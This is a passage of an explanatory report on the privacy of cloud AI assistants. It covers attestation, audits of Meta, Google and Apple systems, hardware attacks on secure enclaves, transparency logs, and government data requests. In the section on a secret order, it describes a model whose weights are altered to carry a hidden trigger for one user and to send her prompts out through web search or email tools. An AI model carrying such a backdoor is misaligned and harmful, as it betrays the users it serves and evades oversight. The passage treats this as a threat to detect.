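7. The phone calculates H(PK) and H(B) itself and compares them with the hashes in R. It also checks that N is the number it sent.
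8. The phone checks that M and the other fingerprints have valid proofs from the log, that none has expired or been withdrawn, and that V is recent enough.
9. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise it opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of SK can complete, and sends the prompt.

The hash of PK ties the report to the connection. Without it, an attacker could forward a genuine report from an honest server with its own key, and the phone would encrypt the prompt with that key, which would let the attacker read it. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.

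A phone that completes these steps knows which software it is talking to, but not whether that software is harmless. Its user still has to trust several companies:

- **AMD** must protect its root key and certify only genuine chips. Meta treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as outside the threats it tries to stop.
- **Meta** writes both the server software and the app that performs the check. A changed app could skip the check altogether.
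- **Cloudflare**, which runs the log, must sign only fingerprints that it has recorded.
- **Fastly** passes on the phone's first messages without its internet address, and must not tell Meta who sent them.

### The systems in use

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. Meta has extended its system from message summaries to Incognito Chat, where WhatsApp users talk to Meta's assistant, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

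| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device checks | That the server is running software Apple has approved and publicly listed | That the server can use a key which Google releases only after its own attestation check | The signed hardware report and the log proofs |
| Who can inspect the software | Anyone, since Apple publishes it | Google and auditors it admits; the public sees fingerprints | Eligible researchers, except for the models and system prompts |
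| How the system hides the user's identity | Anonymous credentials and an outside relay | Anonymous tokens and relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly | Anonymous tokens and a Fastly relay, though some later messages can reveal an internet address |
| What can leave the protected machines besides answers | Logs and metrics of types set in advance | Redacted error messages and anonymous statistics | Approved log messages, counters, limited diagnostics and web searches |

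The Google column describes the system at launch. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) said later versions would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Apple has the strongest arrangement for inspection. According to Apple's announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), its devices refuse to send data to a server unless the server proves that it is running publicly listed software. Google at first published only a fingerprint of its software, which lets outsiders see that the software has changed but not what the change does.

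The companies also try to prevent their servers from learning who sent a request. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, lists anonymous authorisation among the main parts of Apple's design. Google does this with a blind signature, in which a server signs a token without seeing it. The server has public numbers n and e and a secret number d. The phone picks a token t and a random number r, then:

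- it sends the server t × rᵉ, keeping only the remainder after division by n
- the server raises this to the power d, which gives tᵈ × r, and sends back the remainder
- the phone removes r and is left with tᵈ, a valid signature on t.

Suppose n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, t = 5 and r = 2. The server receives 7 and returns 28, and the phone calculates the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The phone later presents 5 and 14, which nobody can match to the 7 and 28 that the server handled. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

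Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres. In 2026 it began using Google's data centres too, with processors from Intel and Nvidia and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation relies on at least two independent suppliers for parts that could leak user data if compromised. A stolen signing key from one supplier should therefore not be enough for an iPhone to accept a false attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware in use. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

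Confer, an assistant from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, applies the same approach to a general chatbot. It runs its model in a trusted execution environment, lets the user's device check the attestation, and publishes its code. Stored chats are readable only with keys held on the user's devices.

The ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't work like this, because their providers can read the conversations they store. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings, so people using the main Gemini app shouldn't assume their chats have the same protection.

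### What the auditors found

Two security companies examined Meta's system before its launch, and both found ways to defeat it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious.

One flaw involved settings that the server loaded after the chip had taken its measurement. A Meta employee could have used them to make the server run extra code that copied every message. The phone would still have received a valid attestation, because the measured software had not changed. Another flaw let the hypervisor present a fake hardware device with access to the protected machine's memory, also without changing the measurement.

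The early design also lacked the random number N. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server elsewhere.

Meta fixed these flaws before launch. Of the 28 problems, it fully resolved 16, partly resolved four and chose not to fix eight minor ones. The lack of reproducible software images, a serious problem listed in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), proved harder to solve. Researchers who build a program from its source code should get exactly the file whose fingerprint is in the log. If they can't, they have to study the finished file, where unwanted code is harder to spot.

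The other company, NCC Group, spent 115 working days on the same system. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, reported 21 problems, including network connections that could have let data leave the protected machine. They concluded that users must still trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour in the parts that aren't open source, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

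NCC Group also examined Google's system and found 11 problems, none of which it rated high or critical (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). The larger weakness is in the design, because a central Google system called Borg Prime decides which servers are genuine and could approve a modified one that sends copies of users' data elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues write that this could happen only if "Google, as a whole organization" decided to do it. They consider that power unavoidable, since whoever designs the hardware can always build in a leak.

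The audit did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps, and the auditors relied on Google's internal tools for some of their evidence. For example, to show that programs did not save users' data when they crashed, Google crashed them while the auditors watched over a shared screen.

Apple has published a different kind of review, which covers its controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute (Apple, 2025). Such a review can show whether Apple follows its own procedures, but it doesn't replace testing by people who try to break in. Apple gives outside researchers tools for that testing and pays them for the flaws they find.

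These audits are a good argument for private processing, because companies fixed most of the serious flaws before users depended on the systems. They also show that an attestation can be valid despite an attack if the measurement omits one important file.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that work even if the provider makes no mistakes. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its main board. The attacker has to open the machine and, for TEE.fail, also control its operating system.

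The equipment is cheap. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, put its cost below €50. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap. Those two attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on the newer type. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that says TEE.fail takes three minutes.

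*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. Under the same key, the chips always encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone watching the encrypted memory can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Some older Intel consumer chips resisted this kind of attack because their encryption changed with each write to memory.

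The most valuable secrets are the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker who has them doesn't need to read a genuine server's memory, because a fake server can send the phone the report it expects. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, TEE.fail forged an Intel report with nonsense measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. TEE.fail also ran work on an Nvidia processor outside the protected environment while passing Nvidia's attestation check.

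In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD said the same and planned no update. A software update could not fully fix the weakness, because it is in the part of the chip that encrypts memory.

Attacks on the signing keys don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret of Milan, an older AMD server chip. The chip derives its signing keys from that secret and its software versions, so anyone with the secret could sign a false report that a vulnerable chip is fully up to date.

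### When the attacker is a government

*TEE Anchor* notes that guards at large data centres make the machines there harder to attack, so chip makers can reasonably exclude physical attacks by intruders. But guards offer little protection against someone who is allowed inside. A government could order a provider to admit its technicians, or it could recruit an employee who already works there. The equipment for the attack would cost little.

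Getting one particular person's conversations would be harder. Suppose a provider has 10,000 servers and assigns requests to them at random. A target who sends 20 requests a day would reach a single tapped server about once every 500 days. Apple says of its own system that an attacker who entered one of its facilities would have no technical means of targeting an individual, 9to5Mac reported.

That protects the target better than it protects everyone else who uses the tapped server. An agency could record all the conversations on that server and search them for a name, an employer or a subject. It would be collecting in bulk and would miss most of what any one person wrote, but intelligence agencies have often accepted both.

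An agency with a stolen signing key could gain much more, because it could run many fake servers. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp originally accepted any genuine AMD chip, including one outside Meta's data centres. Meta has since added the identities of its authorised machines to the public log. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a similar remedy, in which an attestation also shows that the machine is in a known data centre.

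Neither remedy stops an agency that has the provider's help, because the agency can take the key from an authorised machine. The agency would still risk detection, because WhatsApp lets users export the attestation details of their requests, and researchers comparing them might notice that one chip appeared to serve more people than one chip could.

Instead of tampering with hardware, a government could use a capability order to make the provider release software that copies prompts. With Apple's and Meta's systems, the new software would need a new entry in a public log, which someone might notice. Identifying the sender could take a second order. Anderson and colleagues considered the most applicable scenario to be a court forcing Google and its relay company to cooperate. They expected Google's planned improvements to make even this detectable.

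Dividing trust among companies therefore protects much less against the US government than against a foreign agency, a hacker or a dishonest employee. Apple, Google, Meta, AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Cloudflare and Fastly are all American, so the same government could send orders to all of them. Even then, each extra company adds lawyers who might object and people who have to keep quiet.

Private processing protects past conversations most strongly, because a server that never stored a prompt cannot produce it later, even under a court order. An agency that wants a user's prompts has to act before the user writes them, and risk being discovered.

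### What providers give up

Providers have good reasons not to run every assistant this way, including that faults become harder to investigate. An engineer investigating a fault normally logs in to the server or studies what was in its memory when it crashed. Meta has disabled such logins on its protected machines, and Google has turned off memory copies after crashes. Log messages can leave Meta's servers only if they match an approved list, which is part of the measured software.

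The design can also waste computing power. Meta's servers don't keep the conversation after each request, so the phone has to send the earlier messages again. The model then repeats calculations that an ordinary service could have stored. A provider also can't train its next model on conversations it can't see, though Google can still collect anonymous statistics.

Abuse monitoring is the hardest thing to replace. Both Google and Meta check answers with safety software inside the protected environment, which can block a dangerous reply. But Meta designed its system so that even the amount of traffic to these checks does not reveal their results. Its staff can't see that someone has asked every day for a week about attacking a school, so they can't ban the account or call the police.

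The loss could be serious, because OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter and Anthropic's discovery of the Iranian surveillance units both depended on access to conversations. Encrypted messaging services lose similar information, but the person who receives a threatening message can still report it. A conversation with an assistant usually includes no second person who could do so.

A provider could let the safety software send a warning when it detects a planned attack. This would restore some of the protection, but it would also create a way for private conversations to leave the server. A government could then ask the provider to add subjects that trigger a warning. Users would be better protected if the rules for sending warnings were public and part of the attested software, but Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, and those are where such rules would be easiest to hide.

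Agents make this problem worse because they need to store information and communicate with the outside world. A server that keeps no data between requests can't run an agent like OpenAI's Dots, so Meta will need a different design for the private version of Muse.

Even web search requires an exception, because the model in WhatsApp's private assistant writes search queries for recent information and sends them in readable form through Meta's ordinary servers. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each prompt, does not attach the user's identity, and lets the user read the queries or turn search off. But a secretly altered model could still put a name, an address and a diagnosis in the queries, since all three fit within 500 characters.

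## How users could detect a secret change made for one person

An attestation can be genuine even if the software it describes is bad, so the user's device needs a list of acceptable software fingerprints, and people outside the company need to see that list. If the provider keeps the list private, it can approve an extra program for one person without anyone noticing.

The usual remedy is a transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of software fingerprints. Outsiders can detect whether an entry has been deleted or altered. Apple's and Meta's private systems both rely on such a log.

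### How the log works

Most modern logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has four entries with fingerprints h₁ to h₄, and H is the hash function. The operator calculates:

- a = H(h₁, h₂)
- b = H(h₃, h₄)
- the root, R₄ = H(a, b).

The operator then signs the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, it sends the phone h₄ and a. The phone already has h₃ from the server's attestation, so it can calculate b and then the root, and compare the result with the signed root. This proof of inclusion stays short as the log grows, with only about 20 hashes needed for a log of a million entries.

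A second proof shows that the operator has only added entries. If two more entries arrive, the operator calculates c = H(h₅, h₆) and a new root, R₆ = H(R₄, c). Anyone who kept R₄ needs only c to check the new root. If the operator had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the result would not match the new root.

Google uses a log of this kind for system services on Android.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing one user a log that contains the bad fingerprint and everyone else a log without it. Each log would pass both checks, so people would discover the trick only by comparing what they had seen. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains the usual defence, in which independent organisations called witnesses follow the log and confirm that each new version extends the last. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a phone can require signatures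 from a minimum number of witnesses before it trusts a proof of inclusion.

The number of witnesses a phone requires determines how many dishonest ones an attacker needs. If a phone requires three of five, the attacker needs three signatures on each version of the log. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so one dishonest witness who signs both versions could be enough. If the phone requires four of five, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

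Programming mistakes can undo this protection. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking software signatures. A program that required evidence from several logs could count one compromised log more than once. The developers have fixed the flaw.

Cloudflare's log for WhatsApp is simpler. Meta says the log is not a Merkle tree, so the phone has to rely on Cloudflare's signature. Valsorda, an engineer who works on transparency logs, notes that newer designs make the user's software check the proof of inclusion itself.

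With Meta's design, a government that could give orders to both Meta and Cloudflare might obtain a signature on a fingerprint that never appeared in the public list. Cloudflare numbers its signatures consecutively, and WhatsApp users can export a report that includes the number, so a researcher might notice that the number was missing from the public list or belonged to another entry. But the reports are off by default, so the target would have to turn them on and show one to somebody who knew what to look for.

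### Matching the software to its source code

Researchers can rely on published source code only if compiling it produces a file with the logged fingerprint. This requires a reproducible build, which is hard to achieve because the build tools may insert the current time into the file or process parts of the code in a different order on each run.

Apple has the same problem that Trail of Bits found at Meta. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple publishes only part of its source code and that researchers cannot reproduce its builds. The finished files also lack labels that would make them easier to understand.

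Apple's published server code checks the signature on a token that authorises requests. In one experiment, Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature with zeros, and Apple's servers still processed the request. Apple had apparently not activated the check, so someone who had read only the published code would have been wrong about what the servers were doing. The flaw didn't expose anyone's prompts, and an attacker would have needed another valid token to use the service.

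### Stopping the provider from picking out one user

A provider could run unaltered software on almost all its servers but send one person's requests to a server with altered software. Anonymous routing is meant to prevent this by hiding whose request it is until the system has chosen a server.

The request first goes through an outside relay. Under *RFC 9458*, the IETF's internet standard for this arrangement, the relay sees the user's internet address but not the content. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that then offers the phone a small group of available servers without access to the user's identity. The phone encrypts its request only for that group, so one compromised server can read only a small portion of all requests. Apple says outsiders can check statistically whether the selection is fair.

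The provider also has to give everyone the same encryption keys. If it gave one user a unique key, it could recognise that user whenever a request used it. Trail of Bits listed key changes among the ways Meta's system could have revealed users' identities. Meta relies on Fastly to distribute the keys, which makes it harder for Meta to give one person a special key.

Apple's tokens have a related weakness. Each device receives a longer-lasting token and uses it to obtain single-use tokens for its requests. Dittmar and colleagues found an extra value that lets the server connect the single-use tokens to the longer-lasting one. The server could therefore link requests from the same device, but not identify its owner. If one of those requests contained the user's name, altered software could attach the name to the others.

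Only the server that processes a request receives everything needed to make this connection, so the weakness matters mainly if someone has already tampered with that server. Dittmar and colleagues also used some "single-use" tokens up to five times. They say that after they reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and its checks unchanged.

### One secret order, four ways to comply

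Suppose a secret order requires a provider to copy the prompts of one user, Anna. The provider's assistant runs on protected servers with a public log and anonymous routing.

**The provider could alter the server software.** Anna's phone will refuse to send anything to software that the provider hasn't logged, and once the software is logged, everyone can see that there is a new version. The provider also can't direct Anna's requests to a special server, so it has to install the software widely and have it recognise her from what she writes.

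Code that searches for one woman's name and address would be hard to explain if a researcher found it, so a careful engineer would disguise it, perhaps as a bug that adds prompts containing certain unusual phrases to error reports. Researchers might find the bug and still not know that it was deliberate.

An altered version of Anna's app could skip the attestation check or send a second copy of each prompt elsewhere, as ANOM's phones did. This change would not appear in the log of server software, because the servers would still be running the correct software.

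The FBI's 2016 order against Apple shows that a government may ask for software made for one device. The FOSDEM talk *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025) considers an attacker who has a developer's signing key, controls the update channel and sends a malicious version to only a few people. A public log can make the extra version detectable, though it can't prevent the attack.

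Google now keeps such a log for many of its own Android apps and for parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google says it did not intend to release any app that has its signature, dates from after 1 May 2026 and is missing from the log. The log doesn't cover other companies' assistants. People who use assistants in a web browser are even more exposed, because the site can send them different code each time they open it.

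**The provider could alter the model's weights.** All users normally share the same weights, so the provider would have to train the model to react only to something about Anna. Earlier experiments with hidden triggers showed that such behaviour can be difficult to find. The model would also need a way to send her prompts out, such as a web search or an email tool.

Meta's log includes fingerprints of its private models and system prompts, so outsiders could see that a model had changed. They could not tell whether Meta had added surveillance or made an ordinary improvement, such as better French.

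If Anna asks the assistant to use a connected tool, such as web search or her mailbox, some of her data leaves the protected server. The government could order the search company or mail provider to record it. No one would have to change the assistant, so every attestation would remain correct.

WhatsApp's safeguards for web searches would work less well for a mailbox, because Anna has to sign in under her own account.

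The four safeguards would help in different ways:

| | Log of server software | Reproducible builds | Anonymous routing | Log of apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered server | Shows that the software changed | Help researchers find what changed | Makes the provider install the change widely | No help |
| Altered app | No help | Help if Anna can have her copy examined | No help, since the app knows who she is | Shows that her version is unlisted |
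| Altered weights | Shows a new fingerprint if the provider logs the weights | Little help, since outsiders can't repeat the training | Makes the provider change the model for many people | No help |
| Copying at a tool | No help | No help | Helps only if the tool doesn't identify her | No help |

An agency that knew all this would probably choose the app or the connected tool, because both avoid the best-protected part of the system and let the agency target Anna without affecting strangers.

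### Why occasional checks are not enough

A log of apps is much less useful if people have to look things up in it themselves. Suppose a fraction p of users receive an altered app, and n users chosen at random check theirs. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one user in a million has the altered app and 10,000 users check, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 percent. An even chance would take almost 700,000 checks. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so one in a million would still be 1,200 people. If only one person received the altered version, 10,000 random checks would have about one chance in 120,000 of finding it. Having the same 10,000 people check again the next day wouldn't help unless the agency had chosen a new target.

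In practice, users don't check at random. A journalist who expects surveillance is more likely to examine her phone than someone who uses an assistant for recipes, so targeting her is riskier than the formula predicts. But she needs a trustworthy way to check, because an altered operating system could show her the fingerprint she expects.

Automatic refusal works far better than random checks. If every phone refuses unlogged server software, it doesn't matter that only one person in a million is a target, because that person's own phone makes the check. The provider has to publish the changed software's fingerprint or let the service stop working for that user. An interruption could be a warning, though Anna would probably assume the service was down.

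This is the main advantage that Apple's and Meta's systems have over an ordinary promise of privacy. Their weakest point is the app or operating system that refuses when the check fails, because whoever can replace that software can remove the check.

### What a logged fingerprint cannot show

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small test system to show that software can pass every check and still keep users' data. They were interested in an Apple feature that certifies photographs as genuine. The feature sends the raw image to Private Cloud Compute, where the software must read it to produce the finished picture.

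The researchers wrote two versions of a simplified photo-processing program and put the fingerprints of both in a log. The first version only processed the photographs, while the second also calculated and kept a gradient, a set of numbers that a training program uses to adjust a model. They ran both on 27 photographs. Both versions passed the same attestation and log checks and returned byte-for-byte identical pictures. The researchers could reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of retained data.

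The experiment did not test Apple's real servers or find that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. Both programs passed, as expected, because the researchers had approved them themselves. The experiment is still useful because it shows that comparing the two programs' answers, an easy way to look for spying, would reveal no difference. Someone looking for spying would have to examine the programs or watch what they stored and sent.

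Husain and Nguyen recommend strict limits on what a server can store and send, and independent checks of those limits. This is sensible because confirming that a program can't send data out is often easier than understanding everything it does with the data. Apple already restricts what can leave its servers and erases their storage keys at every restart. An assistant that searches the web or sends email can't have limits that strict.

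Someone also has to examine the software itself. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log's operator from checks on whether the entries are safe. It warns that people often complete some of the checks and assume they have done them all. Programs can check hashes automatically, but judging whether a new release is safe takes skilled people and a lot of time. Meta updates the base software of its protected machines about once a week, so researchers would have roughly 50 versions a year to examine, as well as the programs that run on top of it.

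Researchers may also receive the software late. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates are already available. An altered version could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Its fingerprint would stay in the log, so Apple would eventually have to publish the file or explain why it was missing. That might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but the altered version would already have exposed Anna's prompts by then.

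### Running the model on one's own device

Users can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own computer. Their prompts then never reach an AI company, so a government can't obtain them by serving the company with a disclosure order. There is also no server for the company to alter, and no encrypted answers for someone watching the network to analyse.

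Targeting one person through a downloaded model is also harder. Everyone who downloads the same version should receive the same file, so users can check their copy by comparing its fingerprint with a published one. The model doesn't change until the computer's owner installs another. Even a model with a hidden instruction to report on its user can't send the report while the computer is offline.

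Some risks remain, most of them outside the model. The program that runs it could secretly save or send the conversations, and the operating system could receive an altered update. Police can seize the computer, and an agency can infect it with malware. If the user connects the model to web search or email, those services receive what it sends them. Comparing weights also wouldn't reveal a trigger that the developer had hidden in every copy, because a match proves only that everyone has the same model.

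The larger disadvantage for most people is that a small computer can't run the most capable models. Even if each weight takes only four bits, a model with 8 billion weights needs 4 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, which a good phone or laptop can manage. A model with 32 billion needs 16 gigabytes, and one with 600 billion needs 300, far more than an ordinary computer has. The best open-weight models can probably do most of what people want from an assistant, but the largest of them need a server.

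Apple's products give a rough idea of which AI tasks can run without the cloud. Dittmar and colleagues found that a 2025 version of its Mac software did proofreading, rewriting and image generation on the device, but used the cloud to summarise selected text, make tables and draft email replies. Apple sends its most demanding tasks, which it described in June 2026 as complex reasoning and tool use, to large processors in Google's data centres. Small models will improve, but an agent that reads a year of email and acts on it is still much harder to run at home than a program that corrects spelling.

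A user also needs to know which model is answering. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's software chose whether to run a model on the device or in the cloud without telling the user, and offered no setting to use only the local model. To be certain that nothing leaves the computer, a user would have to disconnect it from the internet or use different software.

A small local model may be good enough for a diplomat drafting a sensitive letter, and it removes more risk than any log could. A ministry or newspaper that needs a stronger model can run a large open-weight one on its own servers. It then becomes the provider, so a court can order it to hand over employees' conversations, and its administrators may be able to read them.

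## What transparency reports and canary statements reveal

People who use an assistant on a provider's servers can rarely find out about secret government demands for themselves. Many providers publish transparency reports, which are periodic counts of the demands they received. Some internet companies have also published warrant canaries, which are statements that they have received no secret order. A company removes the statement if it receives one.

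### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI received eight government requests for the content of users' conversations. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The table shows the number of requests for each half-year since the start of 2024, except the first half of 2025. The numbers in brackets are the requests in which OpenAI disclosed data, which its overview for 2026 doesn't give.

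| Period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 (0) |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Part of this growth reflects ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 1.2 billion in late 2026, a sixfold increase. Total requests rose about elevenfold, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, so they grew roughly twice as fast as users. Police have probably learned from publicised cases that chats can be useful evidence, and they have more to ask for as chat histories get longer.

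OpenAI still receives few content requests, about one for every eight million weekly users in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, it received 75, while the American phone company AT&T handled 11,506 warrants and similar court orders for stored content such as texts and voice messages.

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to most content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. The company doesn't explain the difference. Criminals have used hacked police email accounts to send fake emergency requests to other technology companies, so OpenAI had good reason to be careful with these.

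Anthropic received far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and supplied data in response to both. It also received 20 requests for account details and supplied data in seven cases. Another seven requests were to preserve data on 29 accounts. OpenAI's tables have no row for preservation requests.

Anthropic received no government requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. Its July 2026 transparency update included the number of accounts banned up to June (11.4 million in six months), but its counts of government requests still ended in December 2025. Six months is a long delay given how fast the numbers are changing. OpenAI's total, for example, more than doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

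Older technology companies publish less information about their assistants. Google's *Transparency Report* includes half-yearly counts of requests since 2009, and Meta and Microsoft also publish counts, but these are mainly company-wide totals that combine requests about email, social media and other services. None of the three appears to publish a separate count for its assistant, so a reader can't tell whether police asked for someone's Gmail or their conversations with Gemini. xAI doesn't appear to publish any count for Grok.

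### Why national-security figures come in bands

The tables above leave out national security letters and orders under FISA, the US foreign-intelligence law. American companies that are under a gag order about such demands may publish only ranges, called bands. Section 1874 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* gives them four options:

| How often | What the company counts | Width of each band | Delay |
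|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters, FISA content orders and other FISA orders separately | 1,000 | Six months for FISA orders |
| Twice a year | The same three categories | 500 | Six months for FISA orders |
| Twice a year | Everything together | 250 | None |
| Once a year | Everything together | 100 | One year |

OpenAI's figures follow the third option. For the second half of 2025 it reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic chose the fourth, which has narrower bands but a longer delay. Its latest figures, 0–99 demands and 0–99 accounts, are for 2024.

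The lowest band always starts at zero. A provider that received one order and a provider that received 249 would both publish "0–249". If the first provider received 240 more orders the next year, its published figure wouldn't change.

The number of orders is also a poor guide to the number of people they affect. AT&T's *Transparency Report* lists 0–499 FISA content demands for the first half of 2025, but 15,000–15,999 targeted "selectors", such as phone numbers. The average demand could therefore have covered between about 30 and almost 16,000 selectors. In the same period, Apple received 500–999 FISA requests for content and provided data on 75,500–75,999 accounts.

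This makes OpenAI's band for accounts more useful than its band for orders. If agencies had used FISA orders to collect from thousands of ChatGPT accounts in late 2025, OpenAI could not have truthfully reported 0–249. The figure is good evidence that agencies were not doing this through orders to OpenAI itself. It doesn't rule out collection through a cloud company, and it doesn't count other people whose emails or messages appeared in a target's chats. OpenAI could also leave the figure out of a later report, because the law allows but doesn't require companies to publish it.

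Under the first two options, a company must also wait 540 days before including its first order for a new service in its figures. The delay doesn't apply to an improved version of an existing service. Suppose Meta used one of these options and received its first order for Muse in October 2026. If Muse counted as a new service, the order could not appear in Meta's figures until the spring of 2028, and even then Meta would add it to the orders for its other products.

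### Twitter's failed challenge

Before 2014, even the total number of national-security demands a company received was secret, according to *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). After Edward Snowden's leaks, the government let companies report the number in broad ranges. Congress wrote a version of this policy into law in 2015.

Twitter wanted to publish more precise figures, so in April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report with the actual number of demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It also proposed narrower ranges that began at one, such as 1–24, and wanted to say when it had received no demands of a particular kind. The FBI replied five months later that these details were classified, and Twitter sued.

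The government argued that exact figures would help its enemies choose how to communicate. A foreign agent might move to a service after seeing that it had never received an order, or leave after seeing a sudden rise. Twitter argued that the ban violated its right to free speech and prevented it from telling users how much surveillance they faced.

In March 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the government. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction on speech to serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. The judges read secret evidence that Twitter's outside lawyers were not allowed to see, and concluded that the restriction met this standard. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. EFF, a US digital rights group, called the ruling "disappointing" and "dangerous".

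The government's argument is strongest for a small service, where a change from zero orders to one could warn a target who knows that the service has few other likely suspects. It seems much weaker for ChatGPT, because a spy among 1.2 billion users would learn little about his own risk from the difference between 40 orders and 140. The public would learn whether agencies were using this power more often.

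### The government's own statistics

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes exact figures for some of its powers. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives these for 2025:

| Power | Orders | Estimated targets | Identifiers collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | 3, one of them a refusal | 349,823 | Not given |
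| Business records | 3 | 3 | 268,369 |
| Records of who contacted whom | 1 | 1 | 19,484 |

The identifiers are mostly phone numbers and email addresses, including those of people who were in contact with a target, so three business-records orders could produce more than a quarter of a million. In 2024 the government obtained eight such orders, but they produced only 63,260 identifiers. Counting only the orders would suggest that this kind of surveillance had shrunk since then.

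The number of Section 702 targets grew from 268,590 in 2023 to 291,824 in 2024 and almost 350,000 in 2025. FISA orders that require probable cause covered only 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them Americans. The FBI issued about 8,900 to 11,200 national security letters a year from 2023 to 2025.

ODNI doesn't break these numbers down by company or type of service, so they don't show how many Section 702 targets use AI assistants. They also exclude what agencies collect under Executive Order 12333 or buy from data brokers.

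Criminal trials reveal very little more. The government has to tell defendants when it plans to use evidence from FISA surveillance. It gave such notice in 12 criminal proceedings from 2023 to 2025, and none involved Section 702. Most Section 702 targets live abroad and will never be tried in an American court.

### Demands that no report counts

Transparency reports cover official demands for data. They leave out several other ways in which governments can get information:

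- **Orders to change a product.** OpenAI and Anthropic have no category for capability orders. British law would also forbid a company from revealing one, as it did with Apple's.
- **Informal help.** A provider can give information to officials without a formal demand, including when it refers a user to the police.
- **Purchases.** An agency that buys data from a broker sends no demand to the provider.
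- **Agency-run products.** ANOM could have truthfully reported that it had received no government requests, because the FBI already had the messages.
- **Demands that other countries keep secret.** AT&T notes that India doesn't permit companies to publish the demands they receive.

OpenAI's counts of government requests also exclude lawsuits between private parties, because the company handles civil requests separately (OpenAI, 2026). The counts therefore omit the 20 million chat logs from the *New York Times* case. By comparison, OpenAI disclosed data on only 84 accounts in response to government requests for content in late 2025.

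Reverse searches are especially hard to see in these reports. If OpenAI searched hundreds of millions of users' conversations for a prompt and found one match, its report would show one request and one account.

AT&T's report contains a similar gap. Police can ask the company for every phone that was near a particular cell tower at a certain time. In the second half of 2025, AT&T received 7,613 such demands and carried out 29,997 searches, which covered 1 hour and 18 minutes on average. It doesn't track how many phone numbers it handed over.

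OpenAI's count of affected accounts would at least reveal a reverse search that matched many people. The 62 content requests that led to disclosures in late 2025 covered an average of 1.4 accounts each, and requests for account details covered 2.1. If OpenAI had given the police a list of thousands of protesters in that period and counted it in this table, these averages would be much higher. Providers could make this check much stronger by also publishing how many reverse searches they run and how many accounts they search.

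### Asking the governments instead

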